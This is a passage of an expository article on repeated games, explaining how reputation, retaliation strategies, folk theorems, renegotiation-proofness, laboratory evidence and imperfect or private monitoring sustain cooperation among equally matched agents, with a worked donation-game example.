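# How reputation sustains cooperation among roughly equal agents in repeated games

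## Repeated games, reputation and agents of equal standing

In game theory, an agent's reputation is what others expect it to do next, based on what it has done. Reputation is one of the main explanations of why self-interested agents cooperate when nobody can force them to. A trader who could cheat a customer may deal honestly because the customer would stop buying or other customers would hear of it. Game theorists model such situations as a repeated game, in which players face the same simple game again and again, to work out when the prospect of later rounds makes it worthwhile to deal honestly now.

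*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of that theory, starts from real cases. Residents of two shantytowns in Lima lend each other money informally. In the model Karlan and colleagues tested there, a borrower who defaults loses the friends who vouched for the loan. On eBay, buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once. Courts deal with only the worst frauds, so the main penalty for a dishonest seller is a bad rating that drives later buyers away.

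### The stage game and the running example

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Theorists call this single encounter the stage game. One player's payoffs are as follows, with the values of the running example in brackets:

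| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −ℓ (−1) |
| **Defect** | 1 + g (2) | 0 |

Both g and ℓ are positive. A player gains g by cheating a cooperator and loses ℓ by cooperating with a cheat. Wolitzky also requires g < 1 + ℓ, which ensures that two players earn more by cooperating, for a combined 2 per round, than by taking turns exploiting each other, for a combined 1 + g − ℓ.

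The running example is a donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the helper gives up c and the other player gains a larger benefit b. With b = 2 and c = 1, mutual help leaves each player with 2 − 1 = 1. A player who takes help and gives none gets 2, and one who gives help and receives none gets −1, so g = ℓ = 1. For other values of b and c, dividing every payoff by b − c restores the scale on which mutual cooperation gives each player 1. Both g and ℓ then equal c/(b − c), a formula that *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity* (2023) gives in different symbols. The temptation rises steeply as b/c falls toward 1. At b = 1 and c = 0.95, a case that *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) includes in its simulations, g and ℓ are 19. At c = b, helping only moves payoff from one player to the other.

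In this example, a pair's average payoff equals the fraction of the time its members help, so an average of 0.7 means 70% cooperation.

Many studies of reputation use a one-sided version of the donation game. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), for instance, draws a donor and a recipient at random in each round, and only the donor makes a decision. If everyone helps, a player who is the donor in half of its rounds and the recipient in the rest averages (b − c)/2 per round, or 0.5 in the running example. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this version is attractive because it isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise the donor's reputation after seeing one act.

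In a single round, defection is the only rational choice. Defecting yields 1 + g instead of 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −ℓ if the partner defects. A player therefore need not guess what the partner will do, and discussion beforehand changes nothing unless it can bind the players. In the donation game, the gain from defecting is the same in both cases: what the player saves by not donating. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain may be larger against a cooperator (g > ℓ) or against a defector (ℓ > g). This difference matters when players must judge each other by simple records.

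All of this assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about. Somebody who enjoys helping enough is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Telling enjoyment of helping apart from concern about later consequences takes an experiment, and Wolitzky's survey describes one that Habyarimana and colleagues ran in Kampala. Their subjects decided how much money to give another person. They were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient could not see who the giver was, but gave their own group substantially more when the recipient could. The usual reading is that people feared later consequences within their group, although the experiment had no later rounds.

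### What changes when the game goes on

Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation when players know which round is the last. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly twenty rounds. Both defect in the twentieth because no later round can reward cooperation. Cooperating in the nineteenth therefore cannot bring about cooperation in the twentieth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome for rational players in such a game. Real players often cooperate more than this result predicts. Flood and Dresher invited the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams to play a hundred rounds, and the two men often cooperated.

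This argument does not apply to a game without a known last round. The game need not last forever. A constant chance of stopping after each round is enough, because the expected number of remaining rounds then stays the same however many have been played. This is not true if the game must end by a fixed date, even if it could stop earlier at an uncertain time, because the time remaining shrinks to zero.

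The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that play continues, or for the product of the two. A player who earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in successive rounds has the repeated-game payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the same scale as one round's payoff, so earning 1 in every round is worth 1. At δ = 0.9, which corresponds to a 10% chance of stopping after each round, an extra 1 in the first round adds only 0.1 to the total, while earning 0 instead of 1 in every later round subtracts 0.9.

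A strategy in a repeated game is a plan that picks an action for every history a player might have seen. Rasmusen cites a count of over two billion strategies for five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which matches 2³¹, with one binary choice for each of the 31 sequences of the partner's moves that a player could face.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Such an equilibrium can depend on empty threats. For example, a shop might threaten a ruinous price war against any rival that opens next door, and a rival might therefore stay away. Neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the shop would lose more by fighting than by sharing the market if the rival did open. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form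 a Nash equilibrium from every history onward, including histories that never occur when everyone follows their strategy. Permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, and is therefore a credible punishment, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 0, since a player whose partner always defects can defect as well. In some games the punishers have to be unpredictable. In an example from Rasmusen, the target can secure 1 if it knows which of two moves the punisher will make, but only 0 if the punisher chooses between them by coin toss. No equilibrium can leave a player below its minmax payoff. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that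 give each player more than its minmax payoff.

### What the players see

Threats work only if players learn something about past actions, which theorists call monitoring. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, distinguishes three kinds. Under perfect monitoring, everybody sees every action. Under public monitoring, everybody sees the same signal, which may be noisy. For example, firms that have secretly agreed to restrict output all observe the market price, but a low price may mean either that one of them cheated or that demand was weak. Under private monitoring, players see different signals. If the firms set prices in secret and each observes only its own sales, a firm that loses customers does not know whether its rivals have noticed anything wrong.

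Monitoring can be private even without noise. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, each player may see its own partner's action perfectly and learn nothing about the other pairs. Because the players have no shared history from which to start afresh, theorists usually look for a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best at every point, given what that player has seen and what it can infer about the rest.

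### Two meanings of reputation

Economists use "reputation" to mean both a record of what a player did and a belief about what kind of player it is.

In the model of Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, every player carries a record. Two players who meet see only each other's records, and a fixed rule updates both records after they play. Players with good records behave well because a bad record would lose them future cooperation, not because they are more virtuous than others, and their partners can rely on them for the same reason. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that the term "reputation" adds little to the analysis when it only describes this kind of play. In the standard repeated game, a firm's history of good work gives customers no reason to think good work is more likely now than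 at the start. Past and future behavior are linked in some equilibria but not in others.

Belief-based models add uncertainty about a player's type. The player is most probably an ordinary strategic player, but may be a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule whatever the payoff. Its reputation is the probability that others assign to its being a commitment type. Suppose others initially believe there is a 1% chance that a partner always cooperates, and that a strategic partner would cooperate half the time. By Bayes' rule, one act of cooperation raises this probability to about 2%, and seven in a row raise it to about 56%. A single defection reduces it to zero. A strategic player therefore has a motive to act like the commitment type, at least for a while.

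A reputation can be a record that a player wants to protect or evidence about the player's character. The difference affects behavior when both players learn that the next round is the last. A strategic player with a spotless record will defect because the record has lost its value, while a cooperative type will cooperate as before. Everyday reputations are usually a mixture, since buyers can treat a seller's ratings as both.

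### What "roughly equal" means

Here, "roughly equal" stands for three conditions that together allow agents to discipline each other without anyone in charge. It is not a technical term in this literature.

Agents of equal standing must be similarly patient. Much work on reputation assumes unequal patience. Mailath and Samuelson's leading example is a firm that lives forever and faces a new customer in each period. Each customer plays only once, so promises and threats about later rounds cannot influence them. Equal patience also makes it harder to win trust by persistence. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, observes that the time one player will spend proving itself then grows in proportion to the amount of proof the other can insist on.

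Their payoffs and outside options must also be similar. In the running example, a player with no alternative loses 1 per round when its partner stops cooperating, while a player that could earn 0.9 elsewhere loses only 0.1, so the same threat barely deters it.

Finally, each agent must be able to hurt the others by withholding cooperation. An agent that can take the benefit by force does not need the others' consent, even if its payoffs closely resemble theirs. If the others cannot punish an agent enough to make cooperation its best choice, it is a dominant party, and the mechanisms below no longer restrain it.

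The players need not be identical. Rasmusen classes employment with the prisoner's dilemma as a two-sided dilemma, although the employer decides on a bonus and the employee decides how hard to work. Agents may differ in skills, information and costs, provided each still loses more from a breakdown than it gains by cheating. Being identical is also not enough to sustain cooperation, because two perfect copies that could each earn 1 on their own have nothing to withhold from each other.

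### Four ways to make cheating costly

In direct reciprocity, the same partners meet repeatedly, so an agent can retaliate against a partner that defects. The agent must recognise its partner and know at least roughly what the partner did before, but it does not matter what outsiders know. Beliefs about a partner's type can also sustain cooperation. They rely on the same observations, but each player must also think it possible, even if unlikely, that the other is committed to a rule. Cooperation can then last for most of the game, even when everyone knows which round is last.

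When partners change from round to round, someone other than the victim has to punish a defector. Economists call this community enforcement. In the simplest version, players don't know each other's identities or histories. A player who meets a defector starts defecting on later partners, who do the same, until the defection reaches the original cheater. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, treats this as an extreme benchmark because people usually know something about their partners.

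Agents can use records to learn how a new partner has behaved. This allows indirect reciprocity, which *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) describes as helping someone because it makes others more likely to help the helper later. Somebody has to keep the records and show them to new partners. Clark and colleagues call a record first-order if it holds only the player's own actions, as on eBay, and second-order if it also holds what partners did to that player. Someone reading a first-order record cannot tell whether a player cheated an honest partner or refused to help a cheat.

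## Retaliation between fixed partners

When the same two agents keep meeting, one that is cheated can retaliate by withdrawing its cooperation. Under the grim trigger strategy, the harshest simple form of retaliation, an agent cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. The threat deters cheating if the future cooperation an agent would lose is worth more than what it would gain by cheating once.

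Suppose cheating would gain a player G in the current round and cost it L in every later round. The later losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L + …, which equals L × δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore does not pay if

G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ).

The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of the whole future relative to the present round. It is 1 at δ = 1/2 and 9 at δ = 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, G is g, and L is 1 because the cheat's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The condition becomes δ ≥ g/(1 + g), which gives a threshold of 1/2 in the running example. A cheat in that example gains 1 and loses future cooperation worth 0.67 at δ = 0.4 or 9 at δ = 0.9. For donation games in general, the threshold simplifies to c/b, so δ must be at least 0.95 when c is 95% of b.

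Below the threshold, no other threat can sustain full cooperation, because permanent defection already holds the cheat to its minmax payoff. The change at the threshold can be abrupt. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below 1/2, but full cooperation and many other outcomes become possible at exactly 1/2.

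Patient players can sustain cooperation without punishing forever. If they return to cooperation after T rounds of mutual defection, a player who cheats in the running example loses δ + δ² + … + δᵀ. Two rounds of punishment are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. One round is never enough, because the loss of δ is smaller than the gain of 1 from cheating.

Tit-for-tat is milder still. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If both players use it and one defects once, the two take turns defecting from then on. In the running example, this deters the first defection if δ is at least 1/2. But the threat is not credible, because the victim would do better to ignore the offense. Rasmusen points this out for players who do not discount the future, and it also holds in the running example for every δ above 1/2. At δ =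 0.9, retaliating starts an alternation worth about 0.58 per round to the victim, while forgiving restores cooperation worth 1. Tit-for-tat against itself is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, whereas grim trigger is both.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the folk theorem

In 1971, the economist James Friedman extended the logic of grim trigger to other games. He showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some equilibrium of the stage game does. They play the agreed actions until someone deviates, then play that equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because nobody can gain by departing from an equilibrium.

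In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's result covers everything the folk theorem allows, since mutual defection gives both players their minmax payoff. In other games, players can often push a cheat's payoff well below what it would get in the equilibrium of a single round. For example, two firms that choose how much to produce each make a profit in that equilibrium, although either could flood the market and leave the other with nothing. Friedman's result does not show that the firms can sustain an outcome in which one of them earns less than this profit.

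Harsher punishments may hurt the punisher more than the target. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the target gets 0 in each round of punishment while the punisher gets −2. The punisher will do this only if refusing brings a worse punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must face a still worse one for refusing. Players who do not discount the future can make each punishment in the chain longer than the one before. With discounting, each extra round adds less, and even an endless loss of 1 per round, starting next round, amounts to only δ/(1 − δ) in present value. For any given δ below 1, the chain in this example therefore reaches a punishment that no further threat can enforce.

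For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by having both players minmax each other at once for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the agreed actions. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. Both players go along with the punishment, however unpleasant, because deviating earns them at most their minmax payoff in that round and postpones the return to cooperation.

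With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone simultaneously, so the proof rewards the punishers instead:

1. Everyone plays the agreed actions.
2. If one player deviates, the others minmax it for long enough to wipe out the most it could have gained.
3. Everyone then moves to a new arrangement for good. The deviator gets less than under the original agreement, and each punisher gets a small bonus compared with what it would have received as the deviator.

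If any player departs from step 2 or step 3, step 2 starts again with that player as the target. A player who refuses to punish avoids a loss that lasts a limited number of rounds but gives up a bonus that lasts forever. Suppose punishing lowers a player's payoff by 2 per round for five rounds, and the bonus raises it by 0.1 per round from then on. At δ = 0.995, the bonus is worth about 19.5, while the total loss from punishing is at most 10. Any bonus is large enough if the players are patient enough.

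This proof needs a condition on the payoffs: the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. Otherwise it may be impossible to reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator too. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose one of two options, and all receive 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, yet no equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, at any δ. Whatever the players' strategies, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2 each, so the remaining player can get at least 1/4 by choosing it too. Because all three receive the same payoff, the others cannot punish this player later without lowering their own payoffs.

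Punishers sometimes have to choose their moves at random, but the other players see only the moves and can't tell whether the choice was random. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by adjusting each punisher's later bonus so that it earns the same overall whichever of its prescribed moves it makes.

### Linking two games

Partners often deal in more than one matter, and an agreement that is easy to keep in one can help sustain a harder one in another. Suppose two players with δ = 1/2 play two prisoner's dilemmas side by side, with g = 0.5 in game A and g = 1.4 in game B. Future cooperation in each game is then worth 1.

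| | Gain from cheating | Future cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Game A alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Game B alone | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both games linked | 1.9 | 2 |

If the players treat the games separately, they can sustain cooperation in A but not in B. If they agree that a defection in either game ends cooperation in both, a player who defects in one may as well defect in both at once. That player then gains 1.9 and loses 2, so cooperation holds in both games. The loss from defecting exceeds the gain by 0.5 in game A, which is enough to cover the shortfall of 0.4 in game B.

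Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, analysed how meeting in several markets affects cooperation between firms, where cooperation means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. In this simple setting, linking two identical games does not make cooperation easier to sustain, because it doubles both the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation. Linking also makes mistakes more damaging, since one misread action can end cooperation in both games.

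### When players know the last round

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot sustain cooperation, however patient they are, if both know which round is last. By backward induction, grim trigger then fails to deter defection in any round. Rasmusen shows that even threats a player would not carry out cannot help. A plan that leads to cooperation in the last round cannot be part of any Nash equilibrium, because the same plan with a defection in that round would earn more, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round in turn.

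Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that the same reasoning undermines a reputation for toughness. His example is a chain store with branches in 20 towns that faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. A price war costs the chain money, so it is worth starting only if it scares off competitors in later towns. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share the market there and, by backward induction, in every earlier town. Game theorists call this the chain store paradox, because real firms do seem to fight for the sake of their reputation.

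The unraveling depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has two, and both players prefer the same one, they can agree to play the better one in the last round if nobody has cheated and the worse one otherwise. This gives them something to lose by cheating in earlier rounds. Cooperation can also last for most of a finite prisoner's dilemma if the players are uncertain about each other's type.

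Experiments support part of the theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005), subjects played some prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random and others with a fixed number of rounds. They cooperated more when the end was random, even where the expected length was the same. The difference is less clear in other games. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016), a survey of such experiments, cites a comparison in which groups contributed no more to a shared fund when the end was random. However, contributions fell more sharply between the first round and the last when the groups knew which round was the last.

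### Good and bad equilibria

A random ending makes cooperation possible but does not rule out other outcomes. Two players who expect each other to always defect will always defect, however patient they are. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that a particular behavior occurs in some subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behavior does.

Some equilibria are very unequal. In the running example, suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates in 60% of rounds. The first averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round, and the second averages 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If both are patient enough, they can sustain this by threatening to defect permanently after any departure from the pattern. The exploited player accepts this because 0.2 is better than the 0 from permanent defection. In the limit, one player can get almost 1.5 per round and leave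 the other with almost nothing, even though both face the same payoffs and are equally patient.

Players must therefore agree on an equilibrium as well as be patient enough to sustain it. If a player who uses tit-for-tat meets one who uses suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, the two take turns defecting forever. Their average payoff is about 0.5 instead of 1, even though each is ready to cooperate with a cooperator. Two players who both use suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperate.

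### Punishments that both players would rather drop

Players who can negotiate an equilibrium can also renegotiate after one of them cheats. Under grim trigger, both would then get a payoff of 0, so both would gain by forgiving the offense and cooperating again. If they expect to do that, the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find it inconsistent to assume that players can sustain cooperation and yet will abandon it because one of them cheated once.

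A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations. Grim trigger fails this test, since permanent defection is worse for both than permanent cooperation.

A punishment that compensates the victim passes the test. In the running example, suppose that after a defection the cheat must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the cheat refuses, the same punishment is due in the next round. A player who cheats gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, a discounted loss of 2δ, so cheating is unprofitable if δ is at least 1/2. A cheat who accepts the punishment averages 2δ − 1 from the punishment round on, which is at least as good as refusing under the same condition. The victim gets 2 in the punishment round and so has no reason to waive it.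 At δ = 0.9, the victim averages 1.1 from that round on and the cheat 0.8.

Repayment thus supports cooperation at the same threshold as grim trigger, and the dispute ends after one round. The cheat accepts the victim's defection without retaliating, which avoids the endless alternating defections of tit-for-tat.

Farrell and Maskin generalise this idea to other two-player games. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if, for each player, some pair of actions holds that player below its agreed payoff while giving the other at least as much as agreed. The original proof contained an error. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) corrected it under slightly more demanding conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. The running example does not depend on this proof, because the calculation above checks it directly. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in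 Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every two-player game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes no payoff, provided the players are patient enough.

So renegotiation damages cooperation between two players less than the failure of grim trigger might suggest. It matters most when their payoffs rise and fall together, because punishing the cheater then also hurts the victim. The test does not help players choose a good equilibrium. Permanent defection from the first round also passes, since that equilibrium contains no better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin also propose a stricter test that compares different equilibria, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

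### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran computer tournaments in which the strategies played each other. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, 14 game theorists entered the first tournament, in which the games had a fixed length. The second attracted 62 entries, some from readers of personal computer magazines, and its games ended at random, with δ = 0.99654 and an average length of 289 rounds. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won both tournaments.

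Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a game, because it defects only after the partner has. It won on total points by establishing cooperation with many partners while limiting its losses against those who would not cooperate. That success depended on the other entries. Among players who cooperate unconditionally, for example, constant defection earns the most. Because δ was so high in the second tournament, its results also provide little evidence about situations in which the future is barely valuable enough to deter cheating. Dal Bó and Fréchette also note that the strategies that perform best in a tournament need not be the ones people use.

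### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters let chance decide after each round whether a repeated game continues, and tell the subjects the probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the original data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, including some one-shot games, for which δ = 0. The data contain 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects under 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ. In each repeated game, subjects kept the same partner throughout and saw all of that partner's moves. They usually changed partners between games, and everyone had the chance to play at least seven games. Papers co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also hold in the data from other researchers.

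The prospect of future rounds affects cooperation much more once subjects have experience. For g = ℓ = 0.5, the survey estimates that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in subjects' first match, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. This helps explain why Roth and Murnighan, whose subjects played only one match at each δ, found a modest effect in 1978.

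The survey also compares treatments where full cooperation can be an equilibrium (δ ≥ g/(1 + g)) with treatments where it cannot. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match. Its last two rows apply a stricter condition, risk dominance, which takes account of doubt about the partner.

| | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
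| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

When cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, it largely disappears as subjects gain experience. When it can be, only about half the subjects cooperate on average, and the rate varies widely between treatments. At δ = 0.875, 86% cooperated in the first round of the seventh match when g and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5. Cooperation can easily be an equilibrium in both treatments, since the minimum δ required is 0.25 in the first and 0.33 in the second.

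The equilibrium condition predicts poorly because it ignores ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. It gives the conditions under which cooperating is worthwhile for a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate too, but subjects who meet a stranger can't be certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore consider a player who thinks the partner will follow either grim trigger or constant defection, and calculate how likely grim trigger must be for the player to do better by choosing it too. In the running example this probability is (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 1/2 the player must be certain that the partner will follow grim trigger, but needs only 50% confidence at δ = 2/3, 33% at δ = 0.75 and 11% at δ = 0.9.

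Cooperation is risk dominant if a player needs no more than 50% confidence in its partner to cooperate. This requires δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which raises the threshold in the running example from 1/2 to 2/3. When cooperation can be an equilibrium but is not risk dominant, subjects cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games. Risk dominance does not guarantee that most subjects will cooperate, because cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is worthwhile despite considerable doubts about one's partner. Cooperation is risk dominant in both treatments with δ = 0.875, but the treatment with high cooperation requires only about 5% confidence, while the other requires about 35%.

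An experiment that Dreber and colleagues published in 2008 included the running example at δ = 0.75. Researchers later estimated from the subjects' moves that 40% used tit-for-tat, 21% grim trigger, 9% suspicious tit-for-tat and 30% constant defection. When g and ℓ were 2 instead of 1, the estimated share of constant defectors rose to 64%. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium with those payoffs, but a player must be at least 67% confident that the partner will reciprocate for it to be worth trying. The two groups had only 22 and 28 subjects.

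In 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports strategies, most subjects use constant defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation is rare in nearly all of the treatments. People who cooperate therefore mostly do so under threat of retaliation, as the theory assumes, although many use tit-for-tat even though its threat to retaliate is not credible.

Experience also changes how much subjects trust the next partner. If a partner cooperated in the first round of one match, the subject was 12 percentage points more likely to start the next match by cooperating. Subjects were also about six points more likely to start by cooperating after a match of 15 rounds than after one of five, even though most of those Dal Bó asked in his 2005 experiment knew the average length of a match. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when subjects begin with about as much confidence in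 their partners as cooperation requires, chance differences in early matches could lead to very different behavior in the long run.

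## Cooperation when actions are seen imperfectly

Retaliation falls on innocent players when an honest action can look like a defection. Take two players in the running example who use grim trigger. Every defection comes to light, but in each round of mutual cooperation there is also a chance q of a false alarm, which both players see and neither can tell from a real one. They earn 1 in the current round and keep the value of cooperation, V, with probability 1 − q:

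V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q)V, so V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, V is 0.69, compared with 1 if there were no errors. Greater patience lowers V to 0.17 at δ = 0.99 and 0.02 at δ = 0.999, and V approaches zero as δ approaches 1. The first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average whatever δ is, and more patient players give those early rounds less weight relative to later ones.

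Grim trigger still makes cheating unprofitable if δ(1 − q) is at least 1/2, which raises the minimum δ only from 0.5 to 0.53. But the punishment is much larger than deterrence requires, and the players now sometimes have to carry it out.

### Temporary punishment

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which a low market price may reflect either cheating or weak demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of rounds before restricting it again. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They still carry out the price war because each firm would overproduce if low prices had no consequences.

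In the running example with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, two rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, and cooperation is then worth 0.92 instead of 0.69. If a real defection sets off the alarm only half the time, the punishment has to last four rounds and the value drops to 0.87.

Some loss is unavoidable as long as both players suffer the same punishment. Let p be the chance that a defection triggers an alarm, and L the total loss that an alarm brings each player. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from q to p, so deterrence requires (p − q)L ≥ g. False alarms then reduce each player's payoff by an average of qL per round, which is at least qg/(p − q). However patient the players are, their average payoff therefore cannot exceed 1 − qg/(p − q), which is about 0.95 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 1/2.

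Players can reach this limit with a strategy that responds to an alarm with permanent defection only some of the time. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) calls this a tolerant trigger strategy. At δ = 0.9 and p = 1, it is enough to defect forever with a probability of about one in eight after each alarm, provided both players can see the random draw that decides it.

It is less clear that people behave this way. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory and a rival theory in the laboratory. It found some support for both, but the data fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

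### Punishing the likely culprit

The loss can shrink further if the signal carries some information about who cheated. Suppose each player in the running example may skip helping in a small, agreed share of rounds. When the signal points to player A, player B gets one of A's future skips. In that round A gets −1 instead of 2, and B gets 2 instead of −1, so A loses 3 and B gains 3. A mistaken accusation therefore hurts A but doesn't lower the pair's total payoff. Each skip lowers that total by 1, but false accusations against the two players mostly cancel out over a long period, so patient players need few skips.

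Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public monitoring in 1994. As Wolitzky states it, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs in the interior of the feasible set that give everyone more than some equilibrium of the stage game does. This version assumes that the signals meet a condition called pairwise full rank at every efficient combination of actions, and that the feasible set meets the earlier condition on its dimensions.

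Pairwise full rank has two requirements. Any deviation by a player must change the probabilities of the signals, so that it can be detected. A deviation by one player must also change them differently from a deviation by another, so that the others can tell who deviated. A market price fails the second requirement if it falls equally whichever of two identical firms overproduces. With two players and two actions each, the signal needs at least three possible values, so an alarm that is either on or off is not enough.

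The signal can be barely better than chance, however, because large differences in future payoffs can make up for weak evidence. Players must be patient for this to work, and the theorem does not specify how patient, which becomes important in large groups.

### When each player sees something different

Private monitoring lacks the public signal that lets everyone know when a punishment has begun. Suppose two players intend to use grim trigger, and A receives a signal that B defected. If A is confident that B has followed the plan, A will attribute the signal to error and expect B to keep cooperating. Retaliating would then start a conflict that A could avoid. But if players ignore bad signals, nothing deters defection.

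One solution makes each player's best choice independent of what it believes the other has seen. Suppose δ = 0.9 in the running example and each player misreads the other's move 5% of the time. Both always cooperate after seeing cooperation, and cooperate with probability 0.38 after seeing defection. Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its chance of receiving help in the next round from about 41% to 97%. That increase is worth 0.9 × 2 × 0.56, or about 1, so the player is indifferent between helping and not helping, whatever the other has seen. Cooperation is worth about 0.94 to each player.

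*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) characterises the payoffs that such strategies can sustain. These strategies support a large set of outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma but do not yield a folk theorem in most other games, even as the noise vanishes. They are also fragile, because an indifferent player has no reason to prefer the exact probabilities that keep its partner indifferent.

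Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that the folk theorem holds for two players under almost all private monitoring structures in which each player's signal can take enough different values, even if the players cannot talk or see a public coin toss. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that if the players can talk, it is enough that each player's deviations are detectable, at least for payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. These results show that suitable strategies exist for sufficiently patient players, but not that two players would find them.

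### Large groups and aggregate signals

Group size need not matter if nobody makes mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a public signal that shows only whether anybody defected. Any player's defection would change the signal, so this one bit per round can support cooperation at the same δ in a group of any size.

Small errors undo this. If each player defects by accident 1% of the time, a deliberate defection changes the signal only when no other player has defected. The chance of that is 37% in a group of 100 and about 1 in 23,000 in a group of 1,000.

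The group could instead react only when the number of defections reaches a threshold. One player's choice then matters only if the others' slips leave the count exactly one short. The probability of this is called the pivot probability. With N players and a slip rate of ε, the count has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)N), and the pivot probability is at most about 0.4 divided by that standard deviation. For ε = 5%, this maximum is 5.8% with 1,000 players and 1.8% with 10,000, so as the group grows, each player has less reason to worry that their own defection will trigger the group's reaction.

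More information per round or more patience can compensate. If the signal carries K bits per round, meaning that it has 2ᴷ possible values, the decisive quantity is

(1 − δ)N/K.

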